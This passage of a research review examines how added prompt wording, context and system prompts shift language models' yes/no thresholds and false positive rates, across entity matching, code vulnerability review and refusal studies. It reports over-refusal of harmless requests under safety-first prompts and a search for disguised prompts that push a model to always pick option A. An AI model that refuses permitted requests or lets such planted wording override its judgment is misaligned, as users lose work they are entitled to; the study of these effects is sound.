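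Content-free inputs are not always neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating with "N/A" left GPT-J biased towards the positive label on sentiment tasks. The problem is worse when the task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model given "N/A" for both texts may judge that one follows from the other because they are identical. Entity matching has the same problem, since two descriptions that both read "N/A" do match. The measured prior for "yes" would be too high, and dividing by it would make the model miss real matches. Random words fail on such tasks too, possibly because the model finds accidental links between them.

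Zhou and colleagues' batch calibration uses the average score of the real items as the prior. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared it with the older methods on five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. In 45 of the 86 combinations of a model and a pair of label words, the model gave almost every item the same label, even though the examples in the prompt were balanced. Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of the 45. Batch calibration restored the balance of answers in all 45 and the accuracy in 36.

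The test items in that study were split evenly between the two labels, which suits a method that sets the threshold at the average score. When positives are rare, the average is close to the score of a typical negative. In the worked example with 100 matches in 1,000 pairs, where matches score 1.5 on average and non-matches score 0, batch calibration would set the threshold at 0.15. The false positive rate would be 44%, and the model would report about 396 false matches instead of 143.

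*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this by averaging over a small set of items with equal numbers of each label. About 100 items were enough, but someone has to label them. A correction calculated with one prompt format and applied to another kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 65 of 624 cases. The formats differed in whether they included a one-line instruction and worked examples, so a correction calculated before someone adds a domain statement may not hold afterwards. The 12 open models in this study leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, so a model's existing bias need not favour false positives.

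Contextual calibration works better with two labels than with many. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests of the smaller Llama 3.1 models, it raised accuracy in seven of eight yes-or-no comparisons but lowered it in all eight comparisons with four options. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tests it on eight datasets with larger sets of labels and no examples in the prompt. There, it lowered Llama 3.1's average macro-F1 from 30.6 to 5.7.

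### "Product descriptions" and "entity descriptions"

The closest test of naming the domain comes from entity matching, where researchers have compared prompts that say what kind of thing the model is matching with prompts that do not. In *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching*, Peeters and Bizer (2023) gave GPT-3.5 433 pairs of product offers, of which 50 matched. They chose a set with many difficult pairs. Some prompts asked about "product descriptions" and others about "entity descriptions". Some asked whether the descriptions "match" and others whether they "refer to the same real-world" product or entity, and only some required a yes or no.

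The number of matches is known, so the reported precision and recall give the number of false positives:

| Wording of the question | Answer format | Data shown | False positives, "entity" | False positives, "product" | Recall, "entity" | Recall, "product" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refer to the same" | free | title | 51 | 20 | 100% | 98% |
| "refer to the same" | yes or no | title | 29 | 20 | 100% | 98% |
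| "match" | free | title | 21 | 31 | 98% | 98% |
| "match" | yes or no | title | 16 | 17 | 98% | 98% |
| "match" | yes or no | brand, title | 12 | 15 | 94% | 96% |
| "match" | yes or no | brand, title, price | 14 | 35 | 70% | 84% |

Naming the domain reduced false positives in both prompts with the longer question and increased them in all four with the shorter one. The totals were almost equal, at 143 false positives with "entity" and 138 with "product". "The same real-world entity" could cover two models from one product line, so "product" may have made the longer question more precise. The word "match" in the shorter question is vague in a different way, and adding "product" did not reduce false positives there.

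The last row looks most like the predicted harm. With the price included, using the word "product" raised the false positive rate from 3.7% to 9.1%, but it also raised recall. Since d′ is 2.3 for both prompts, the model had only become more likely to answer yes. A shift in the label prior would produce this pattern, but this is only one of six comparisons.

Peeters and Bizer concluded that domain-specific wording gives "generally more stable results". When the model saw only titles, F1 ranged from 75 to 84 across the "product" prompts and from 66 to 85 across the "entity" prompts. This advantage disappears when prompts that also show brands and prices are included, because F1 then ranges from 66 to about 85 for both wordings. False positives still varied less with "product", from 15 to 35, compared with 12 to 51 with "entity". Naming the domain removed 31 false positives from the worst prompt,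 so it does not simply push a model towards yes.

Saying "product" had the opposite effect on an older GPT-3.5 model, which gave fewer positive answers. With the longer question, its false positives fell from 66 to 27 and its recall from 100% to 80%. With the shorter one, false positives fell from 21 to 13 and recall from 80% to 68%.

Peeters and colleagues later repeated the comparison with six models and six datasets, two of which contain academic publications instead of products. For each model, four pairs of prompts differ only in whether they name the domain. Naming the domain raised the average F1 over the datasets in 15 of the 24 comparisons. As before, it helped more often with the longer question (11 of 12 comparisons) than with "match" (four of 12). Individual changes in F1 ranged from a gain of 24 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 26 for Llama 3.1, but the average was a gain of 0.25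 points.

The paper reports only F1, with precision and recall in an online repository. One of the largest losses, however, must have come from missed matches rather than false positives. On WDC Products, a set of offers from thousands of online shops, Llama 3.1 scored 44.2 when the prompt asked whether the "entity descriptions" match, and 1.6 when it asked about "product descriptions". An F1 of 1.6 means the model found at most ten of the 259 matches. Both prompts allowed free answers, and only those containing "yes" counted as matches, so the change in wording may have affected the model's phrasing more than its conclusions.

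### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added only a domain statement and counted the false positives. The only direct evidence is therefore the eight comparisons by Peeters and Bizer, which used 433 pairs and two obsolete models. Even these replaced one noun with another instead of adding a sentence. False positives rose in four comparisons and fell in the other four.

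*Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* lists general versus domain-specific wording as a choice to investigate, but its results, from GPT-5.1-mini, do not include that comparison. Kumar and colleagues found that models judging causal links wrongly accepted 40% of indirect links and 28% of pairs with neither an indirect nor a reversed link. Every prompt described the dataset's domain, so the results cannot show whether the description contributed to these false positives.

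*CARE* (2026) compares general and domain-specific prompts for a model that checks medical summaries for missing information. With the domain-specific prompts, the share of sentences flagged as omissions fell from 26.4% to 21.7% on one dataset and from 72.2% to 65.4% on another, rose from 29.3% to 33.0% on a third, and barely changed on two more. These prompts replaced one-line definitions with detailed criteria, so they did much more than name the domain. The flagged share also includes any real omissions, so it doesn't measure false positives alone.

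Background information can create a false positive where a short statement might not. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that receives a post along with background on its topic written by a language model. One post warned that joining the groypers, a far-right group, ruins people's lives. The classifier labelled it hateful after receiving a long passage that linked the group to hateful ideologies. The background also caused false negatives. In one test set, the classifier missed 158 hateful posts, or 3.6% of the set, that it had caught without the background.

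Guidance specific to a domain can likewise make a model answer yes less often. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) tested a prompt that told a model to prioritize product codes when matching listings from two shops. On a trial sample of 67 earlier errors and 50 other pairs, the new prompt corrected 28 errors and introduced one. On all 2,194 pairs, the version with this guidance and some worked examples had a recall of 84.6%, compared with 90.2% for the original prompt. Its precision was 99.4% (about six false positives), compared with 99.9% (about one) for the original, so almost all the additional errors were missed matches.

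Larger changes to a prompt can still substantially change a small model's false positive rate. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) used software to optimise the prompt for matching people and companies on sanctions lists. The precision of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 89.8% to 98.0%, while its recall fell from 98.7% to 94.0%. About 77% of the pairs were matches, so these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 37% to 6%. The software rewrote the whole prompt, so the result doesn't show how much a single sentence about the domain would change the rate.

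## Extra wording and associations learned in training

Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Early instruction datasets relied on templates. A template for news summaries might read "Write a summary of this article", with a slot that researchers would fill thousands of times with articles from an existing dataset. The words "summary" and "article" then appear repeatedly with one kind of output.

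A model trained this way could learn to follow instructions, or it could learn a simpler rule, such as writing a short paragraph whenever "summary" appears. Both give the right output on the training data. But given the instruction "Answer the question without adding a summary", a model using the simpler rule may write a summary anyway, because the word affects the output regardless of what the sentence means. If models learn such rules, a commonsense cue or a domain statement could change an answer through its individual words, even when the model infers nothing from the sentence as a whole.

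In early instruction tuning, models could improve by learning simple rules. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a model with 770 million parameters on more than 800 tasks. They gave one version full task definitions. They gave another only the list of allowed labels for classification tasks, and nothing for most other tasks. The two versions did almost equally well on new tasks. Training on one example per task raised accuracy on new classification tasks from 12.8% to 43%, but picking an allowed label at random gave 42.6%, so most of this gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like.

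The same study shows the limits of this account. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, well above guessing. Alpaca, a model trained on more varied instructions, did use the definitions. Its score on tasks that required written responses fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng removed them.

### Superfluous instructions

In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested whether task words affect answers regardless of meaning. They used FLAN, a public collection of instruction templates, and three models trained on it: FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) and FLAN-UL2 (20 billion). They added "without generating unrelated text" to instructions such as "Answer the following question". The phrase should change nothing, because a proper answer contains no unrelated text anyway.

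They then varied two words in the phrase, following the pattern "without generating {unrelated} {text}". The first slot took ten adjectives, including "unrelated", "irrelevant", "extraneous" and "inappropriate". Native English speakers confirmed that all ten preserved the instruction's meaning. The second slot took eight nouns closely tied to particular FLAN tasks, making 80 combinations in total.

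The researchers chose the nouns by TF-IDF, a measure that scores a word highly in a document if the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere. They treated all the templates for one task as a single document:

tf-idf(t, d) = (count of t in d / number of words in d) × (log(N / n) + 1)

Here t is the word, d is the task, N is the number of tasks and n is the number of tasks whose templates contain the word. The researchers added up each word's scores and divided the total by n, which favours words concentrated in a few tasks. "Sentence" and "question" had almost the same total, about 7.6, but "sentence" appears in 39 tasks and "question" in 16, so their final scores were 0.20 and 0.48. After discarding words with below-average counts, the researchers kept every noun that scored at least 0.19: questions, hypotheses, articles, answers, summaries, words, sentences and contexts.

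As a check, they repeated the experiment with seven nouns from the bottom of the ranking: messages, potentials, terms, definitions, examples, opinions and contents. They tested all the versions on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on BBH, a set of 23 hard tasks with various answer formats. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Added phrase | XL, MMLU | XL, BBH | XXL, MMLU | XXL, BBH | UL2, MMLU | UL2, BBH |
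|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 33.7 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 53.1 | 34.5 |
| "text", varied adjectives | 46.8 | 30.3 | 49.1 | 33.1 | 48.8 | 20.9 |
| Task nouns, "unrelated" | 45.8 | 26.3 | 45.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 14.7 |
| Task nouns, varied adjectives | 46.3 | 27.3 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 16.7 |
| Low-ranked nouns, "unrelated" | 46.8 | 27.6 | 46.3 | 33.1 | 48.3 | 24.2 |
| Low-ranked nouns, varied adjectives | 46.9 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 34.1 | 48.8 | 25.0 |

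The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from FLAN-UL2. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 33.3% when the added phrase contained task nouns, but only to 48.3% when it contained low-ranked ones. In the two FLAN-T5 models, accuracy with the two kinds of noun never differed by more than 3.4 points, so most of the drop came from adding the phrase, whichever kind of noun it contained. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. But FLAN-UL2 also started from a different base model, so size may not explain the difference.

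Individual nouns had very different effects on FLAN-UL2. "Questions" lowered its MMLU accuracy by 35.1 points, to 18.0%, while "answers" lowered it by 1.2 points. On BBH, "questions" lowered accuracy by 26.6 points and "answers" raised it slightly. TF-IDF scores do not explain these differences well. "Answers" ranks above "words" and "sentences", each of which reduced MMLU accuracy by more than 20 points. "Terms" and "definitions" rank near the bottom, yet they reduced accuracy by 14.8 and 9.3 points. The researchers point out that "definitions" is common in a later version of the FLAN templates, which their word counts did not cover.

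A better explanation may be that each noun leads the model to write something different. "Generating unrelated questions" resembles an instruction to write questions, whereas producing answers is already the task. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so FLAN-UL2's score of 18.0% suggests that it often failed to give an option letter at all. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, so any other output would have scored zero even if the model could have picked the right option.

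This kind of mix-up occurs in a BBH task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, where the right answer is "yes" or "no". With the standard instruction, FLAN-T5 XXL often gave a multiple-choice answer such as "(II)". A FLAN template for COPA, the set of questions about everyday causes and effects, also uses the word "plausible" but asks for a choice between options. Adding the superfluous phrase made the model give more yes-or-no answers, and its accuracy rose to about 40%. The harmful association came from the word "plausible" in the original prompt, and the added phrase weakened it.

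The phrase may not be as neutral as the experiment requires. It contains a double negative, and FLAN's templates include only positive instructions, so the models may have handled "without" badly regardless of the noun that followed. "Inappropriate" also means something different from "unrelated", and an instruction not to generate unrelated hypotheses could discourage a model from considering alternatives on a reasoning task. A cleaner test would use the same nouns in sentences that don't describe the output, such as "I will send more questions tomorrow". If "questions" still did the most harm, the word itself would be the likely cause.

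The study shows that a nearly meaningless phrase reduced accuracy in three models that are now several years old. It reports only accuracy, even for the BBH tasks with yes-or-no answers, so it does not show whether false positives rose.

### Wording that favours one label

False positives become more likely if a word in the prompt makes the model favor a particular label. In all three reported cases, the wording did more than add an irrelevant word.

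Kung and Peng describe a task in which the model decides what a marked number in a text refers to, such as a year, an age or a sum of money. One of the seven labels, "REFERENCE", is for numbers that refer to an object mentioned elsewhere. The full task definition names this label eight times and the others no more than once each. A model trained with full definitions predicted "REFERENCE" for 55% of the items, while one trained with only lists of labels predicted it for 4%. Kung and Peng suggest that the repetition caused the difference.

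The label was correct for 94% of the items, so even the higher figure was too low, and the wording in this case moved the model in the right direction. The definition also includes a rule, missing from the bare list, that "REFERENCE" takes priority over every other label when two could apply. The model may simply have been following that rule. Repetition could still matter, since models can copy words from the prompt, but a test would have to vary the number of mentions while keeping the rules fixed.

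In the second case, a word in the prompt was related in meaning to some of the answer labels but did not appear in them. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of asking models which fallacy an argument commits. One method had GPT-4 extract the premises and conclusion, told it that a fallacy is an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, and then asked for the type of fallacy. With this method, GPT-4 answered "No Fallacy" too often where that label was available, and it overused labels connected with causes and generalisations, such as "causal oversimplification". Pan and colleagues speculate that the word "entail" drew the model towards labels with a related meaning.

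But the definition also changes the task. One of the paper's examples of circular reasoning is "I am a great leader because I make great leadership decisions." The premise more or less restates the conclusion, so it does entail it, and a model that applied the definition literally would answer "No Fallacy". A hasty generalisation does fit the definition, because its conclusion goes beyond its premises. However, GPT-4 also tended to label other fallacies as hasty generalisation under the better-performing prompts, so the word "entail" cannot fully explain the errors. If the aim is to detect fallacies of any kind, a wrong "No Fallacy" answer is a false negative, while a wrong "causal oversimplification" answer is a false positive for that type.

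An older case allows an estimate of the false positive rate. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied prompts that make BERT complete a sentence with a fact. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3% of the people in the test. With "[person] has the position of" followed by a blank, BERT gave that answer for 9.5% of them. Inserting "a" before the blank raised that to 50.9%.

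With the second prompt, BERT mislabelled at least 32% of non-bishops as bishops, even assuming it found every real bishop. With the first prompt, it mislabelled at most 13%. Inserting one word therefore at least doubled the false positive rate for "bishop". Accuracy across all positions still rose from 8.0% to 16.1%.

The "a" in the prompt implies that the next word should be a singular noun that begins with a consonant sound, which rules out "ambassador" and favours "bishop". The prompt also came from an earlier project that searched for wordings that scored well on a training set in which "bishop" was the most common answer. Zhong and colleagues warn that such searches tend to find prompts that favour the majority answer. The most extreme example they cite is a string of words including "explorers", "municipal" and "consecrated", which made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

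### Sentence patterns tied to a subject area

Models can also learn associations with the grammar of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech. They argue that the model has learned to connect this grammatical pattern with questions about geography.

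To test whether models can learn such links, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 facts in four subject areas (places, people, organisations and creative works). They gave each type of fact its own vaguely worded sentence pattern. A sentence about a country, for example, said only that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They then trained open OLMo-2 models on these sentences and asked them to complete facts using either each fact's usual pattern or one from another subject area.

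These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter version that had already been trained as an assistant, as the share of facts completed correctly:

| Change to the sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Words replaced at random, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
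| Same meaning, different sentence pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when prompts used a grammatical pattern from another area, but it barely changed when antonyms reversed the prompts' meaning. Random words in the right grammatical pattern gave only 13% accuracy, so grammar alone was not enough, and the Paris example is not typical of how these models behaved.

The large drop is also less surprising because all the sentences claim only that two things are related, so the pattern is often the only sign of which fact the model should supply. Someone given a person's name and the words "is associated with" could reasonably answer with a country, an employer or a religion. A model that uses the pattern to choose is applying what it learned in this training. The experiment shows that models can learn such links when they are very strong in the data, but not how often this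 happens in ordinary training.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained themselves. They sorted prompt templates for labelling the sentiment of tweets by whether the model answered correctly with them, then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. After the replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 on the templates it had got right and 0.36 on the others. The figures were 1.00 and 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.33 in both groups for Llama-4-Maverick.

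This comparison is weak evidence of learned patterns. A template that works once will usually work again after a small change in wording, so the first group should score higher whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they do not know whether those models trained on the templates. They did not test reasoning models. In a separate test on harmful requests, adding sentences modelled on unrelated tasks made OLMo-2-7B refuse less often in some versions and more often in others.

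The OLMo-2 experiment has limited practical implications for adding a domain statement to a prompt. It replaced the only sentence the model had to work with, while "These are product listings" adds a short, common sentence pattern and leaves the question unchanged.

### Spurious prompts found by search

The spurious prompts of Batorski and colleagues, which have no visible connection to the task, look like the strongest evidence that unrelated text can control a model. The researchers found them by an automated search with four stages:

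1. **Generation.** Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, writes 24 candidate system prompts. Its instructions tell it to avoid the subject of the task and to favour themes such as rituals, sealed rooms and night watches. Each prompt must still ask for a direct answer and specify the format of the final line.
2. **Filtering.** A program rejects candidates that use words from the subject anyway.
3. **Mutation.** The target model answers a batch of training questions with each surviving prompt. The generator rewrites the five best prompts into 24 new ones, and the cycle runs three times.
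4. **Selection.** The best few candidates compete on a separate set of questions. The winner then goes to a final test on questions that played no part in the search.

The target models ranged from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These are their average accuracies over seven benchmarks, in percent, alongside their accuracies with a standard step-by-step prompt without examples and with PromptWizard, software that tailors a prompt to each benchmark.

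| Model | Step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

Qwen3.5-27B's large gain seems to come from the short instruction about how to answer, and probably not from the strange content of the prompts. When the researchers replaced most of the text with gibberish but kept a few plain words about answering and formatting, the model scored 55.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 54.4% with the readable spurious prompt and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. Some scores with the standard prompts also look low for a model of this size and date, such as 33% on a set of competition mathematics problems with the step-by-step prompt. Answers in an unexpected format may account for part of the gap.

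Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that make a model always choose the first option. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. In a yes-or-no task that listed "yes" first, a model with a bias this strong would label almost every negative item positive.

However, these prompts hinted at the desired answer. The researchers told the generator that the aim was to make the model choose the first option, and suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". A prompt like that is a disguised instruction rather than an irrelevant detail, and a model that follows it is responding to its meaning. With gibberish prompts, which could not carry such a hint, the model chose option A only 56.7% of the time. The search also did poorly when the goal was harder to hint at. It made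 Qwen3.5-27B answer with a prime number on 15% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a plain command to do so worked 66% of the time.

Even if a prompt found this way were truly irrelevant, its effect would be a poor guide to that of an ordinary stray sentence, because the search keeps the most extreme result. The search produces 96 candidates in four batches of 24. If 96 unrelated prompts changed a model's accuracy by zero points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of them would still be expected to raise accuracy by about 7.5 points. Testing that prompt on new questions confirms that its effect is real, but doesn't make the effect typical. A person who adds "use common sense" is in effect picking one candidate at random, so the relevant figures are the average effect across all the candidates and how widely the effects vary.

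The winning prompts were also specific to the conditions of the search. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on school mathematics with the prompt chosen for it on medical questions, compared with 89.7% with the prompt chosen for it on mathematics. One likely reason is that the medical prompt asked for an option letter at the end, which mathematics problems don't need. But a single prompt found by searching on all seven benchmarks at once worked about as well for Qwen3.5-27B as the separate prompts, averaging 73.3%. For OLMo-3-7B, the shared prompt averaged 53.6%, about four points less than the separate ones.

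A comparison simpler than a search would show whether unneeded wording tends to add false positives in data labelling. A tester could write a few dozen ordinary unneeded sentences before seeing any results, add each one separately to the same yes-or-no prompt, and report the false positive rate for every one. If most of the sentences raised the rate, unneeded wording would tend to add false positives. If the rates were spread evenly around the original prompt's rate, the answers would be sensitive to wording but have no general bias towards yes.

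## Context and cautionary wording that change how readily a model says yes

Some added text can make a model more or less likely to say yes even though the item it is judging has not changed. Examples are a note that a junior developer wrote the code, or a warning that a mistake would have serious consequences. If such text moves only the decision threshold, recall and the false positive rate will rise or fall together, and d′ will stay about the same.

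### Author, framing and prior verdict in code review

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested this on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. The code stayed the same while the text before it changed. Each detail had a reassuring and an alarming version:

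| Detail | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security record | Principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author's performance record | Long-time contributor whose code improves speed | First-time contributor with a history of inefficient code |
| Framing by consequences | Recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach |
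| Framing by task | Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Prior verdict | An automated analysis marked the code "SAFE" | An automated analysis marked the code "VULNERABLE" |
| Prior check | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

The test set had 435 vulnerable snippets in C or C++, each with a harmless counterpart, plus 1,242 Java and 970 Python snippets that were all vulnerable. Only the C and C++ snippets can therefore show false positives. These are the average differences between the two versions, ignoring direction:

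| Detail | Susceptibility, three languages | Recall, C and C++ | False positive rate, C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 33.2% | 22.4 points | 22.2 points |
| Prior verdict or check | 23.5% | 15.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Authorship | 18.4% | 14.0 points | 14.1 points |

Susceptibility is the difference in recall divided by the model's recall with a neutral prompt, so 33.2% does not mean 33.2 percentage points. The averages in the last two columns come from the results for each model.

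Across the 48 combinations of a model and a pair of prompts, each additional percentage point of recall came with 0.99 additional points in the false positive rate. For example, changing the prior verdict from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall from about 61% to 89% and its false positive rate from 51% to 84%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes the two classes, was about 0.25 both times. Precision mostly stayed between 49% and 55% across prompts.

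A d′ of 0.25 is very low, and some of the other models did even worse. With the neutral prompt, LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable snippets and 90.8% of the harmless ones. When a model can barely distinguish the two groups, moving its threshold has to change both rates by about the same amount and keep precision on a balanced set near 50%. The experiment is good evidence that context moves the threshold, but weaker evidence that context does not affect discriminability, because discriminability was already too low to fall much further.

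The models' explanations also suggest that they had not found more flaws. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable snippets safe when the prompt was neutral or named the junior developer as author, but vulnerable when it named the security engineer. Its explanation identified the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. In one case, duplicate names in a file could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory error that did not exist. All nine count as true positives, so the gain in recall overstates how many real flaws the model found.

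GPT-5.2 reacted to the security engineer in the opposite way from most models. It also flagged less code after a prior verdict of "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked almost unaffected by the author's security record, but its answers changed in the expected direction on 12 vulnerable snippets and in the opposite direction on 15.

Of these details, the warning about a security breach is the closest to redundant, since anyone checking code for vulnerabilities already knows why they matter. Compared with the neutral prompt, it lowered average recall by only 0.2 points and raised the average false positive rate by about 1 point, but the change in false positive rate for individual models ranged from a 13-point fall to a 12-point rise. The large framing effect came mostly from the reassuring version, which lowered average recall by 25.4 points. For framing by task, most of the effect came from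 asking for violations, which raised recall by 16.1 points.

### Which of these details are irrelevant

A tool's prior verdict is evidence if the tool works. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the models used the verdicts as a shortcut. They reason that if an alarming verdict only made the model inspect the code more closely, it would find nothing wrong with harmless code, and false positives would not rise.

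That argument is incomplete because the model may treat the verdict itself as evidence. Suppose a scanner flags 80% of vulnerable code and 20% of safe code. Its "vulnerable" verdict then makes the odds of a flaw four times higher. In the earlier worked example, where positives score 1.5 on average and negatives score 0, the best threshold for balanced data is 0.75, and the verdict would lower it to about −0.17. Among snippets with that verdict, an ideal judge's recall would rise from 77% to 95% and its false positive rate from 23% to 57%. A higher false positive rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned badly.

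In real use, most safe code would carry a "safe" verdict, so total errors would fall. In this experiment, every snippet received both verdicts in turn, so the verdicts gave no information about whether the code was safe, but the prompts didn't disclose this. A fairer test would state the scanner's accuracy and compare the model's shift with the ideal shift, as Laubrock did with stated base rates.

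Task framing also changes the request, since checking for compliance and searching for violations are different jobs. Consequence framing indicates which mistakes matter, though it adds no information about the code. A model that flags less after reading about delays from false alarms may be doing what the user wants.

The author's performance record is the least relevant detail, because writing slow code is at most weakly related to writing insecure code. It still had a large effect on the five open models, with an average difference in recall of 24.2 points, compared with 18.5 for the security record. In the three commercial models, the performance record changed recall by 1.1 points or less.

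### An earlier exchange about a different item

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied three open models that were much better at their task, which was to check solutions to mathematics problems for errors. In some conditions, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked a solution to another problem and then responded to a request to repair it. The new question and its instructions were the same in every condition.

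The earlier exchange made the models less likely to report errors. On 465 correct solutions, the false positive rate was 2.8 to 11.5 points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. It was lower in all 15 combinations of model and instruction wording. With the main wording, the unrelated exchange changed the rate by only −0.3 to +1.6 points compared with no exchange.

For Qwen3.6-27B, the false positive rate fell from 18.5% to 15.7% after an earlier check and repair, while recall on 929 incorrect solutions barely changed (90.8% to 90.5%). These figures give a d′, a measure of discriminability, of about 2.2 before and 2.3 after. Across all 15 combinations, the threshold for reporting an error rose, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no statistically reliable change in d′. But d′ may have improved slightly, because their test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes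 in the threshold, and 13 of the 15 estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive.

The researchers had first screened five models by adding a plain restatement or an instruction to be either lenient or strict. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the strict instruction raised the false positive rate by 12.3 points and the plain restatement by 6.8 points. The restatement result looks like a redundant detail adding false positives, although it comes from a screening test on one model. The lenient instruction had no clear effect on that model but lowered the rate by 13.9 points on Ministral-3-14B.

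Two Gemma 4 models showed no clear response to any of the three additions, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The earlier check and repair raised the false positive rate by 1.6 points in one of them. The consistent direction in the main results therefore applies to models chosen because wording affects them.

### System prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the threshold and d′ for refusals, counting a refused harmless request as a false positive. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests and asking for clarification. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a fallback rule for uncertain cases. Ten open models responded to the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28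 to 30 requests each.

The prompts changed the threshold much more than they changed d′. After the effects of the model and the level of detail were set aside, the choice of priority explained 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold and 8% of that in d′. The average threshold c fell from 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. A lower threshold means that the model refuses more readily. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, this change would raise correct refusals from 74% to 82% and false refusals from 4% to 7%.

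More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily, even though only some of the prompts were about refusing:

| Version of the prompt | Threshold c | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| Explicit with a fallback rule | 0.36 | 2.41 |

The differences in d′ were too small to distinguish from chance. Gupta and Tanwisuth attribute the change in threshold to greater clarity, but the longer prompts also mention refusal more often. The vague prompts that favour answering contain only an instruction to be helpful and direct, while the versions with a fallback rule also state when to refuse. A test of clarity alone would use prompts that mention refusal equally often.

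Most of these prompts contain real instructions, so the models were right to respond to them. A few, such as "Be safety-first when responding," are nearly redundant for a model that already has safety training. The published results do not isolate the effect of that sentence.

There are too few results for the three frontier models to give reliable false refusal rates. Only 20 of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were safe, so one more refusal of a safe request would raise a model's rate by five percentage points. The rates also depend on labels from another model, which sorted the responses into refusals and other categories. A human rater agreed with its final labels on 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models, though most disagreements involved responses that offered a safe alternative.

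Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, tested cautionary wording on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. They gave Qwen3-8B four system prompts. The first put helpfulness before safety, the second balanced the two, the third put safety first, and the fourth was "Please refuse to answer me!"

Prompts that emphasised safety increased false refusals, although even an order to refuse did not make the model refuse every request. By default, the model refused 4% to 31% of requests, depending on which of three test sets they came from. The experiment with the four prompts used only harmless requests, so it shows that false positives rose but not whether d′ changed. The effect also seems to depend on the content of the added text, since "Let's think step by step" barely changed false refusals in Kim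 and Kim's comparisons.

### Saying which mistake is worse

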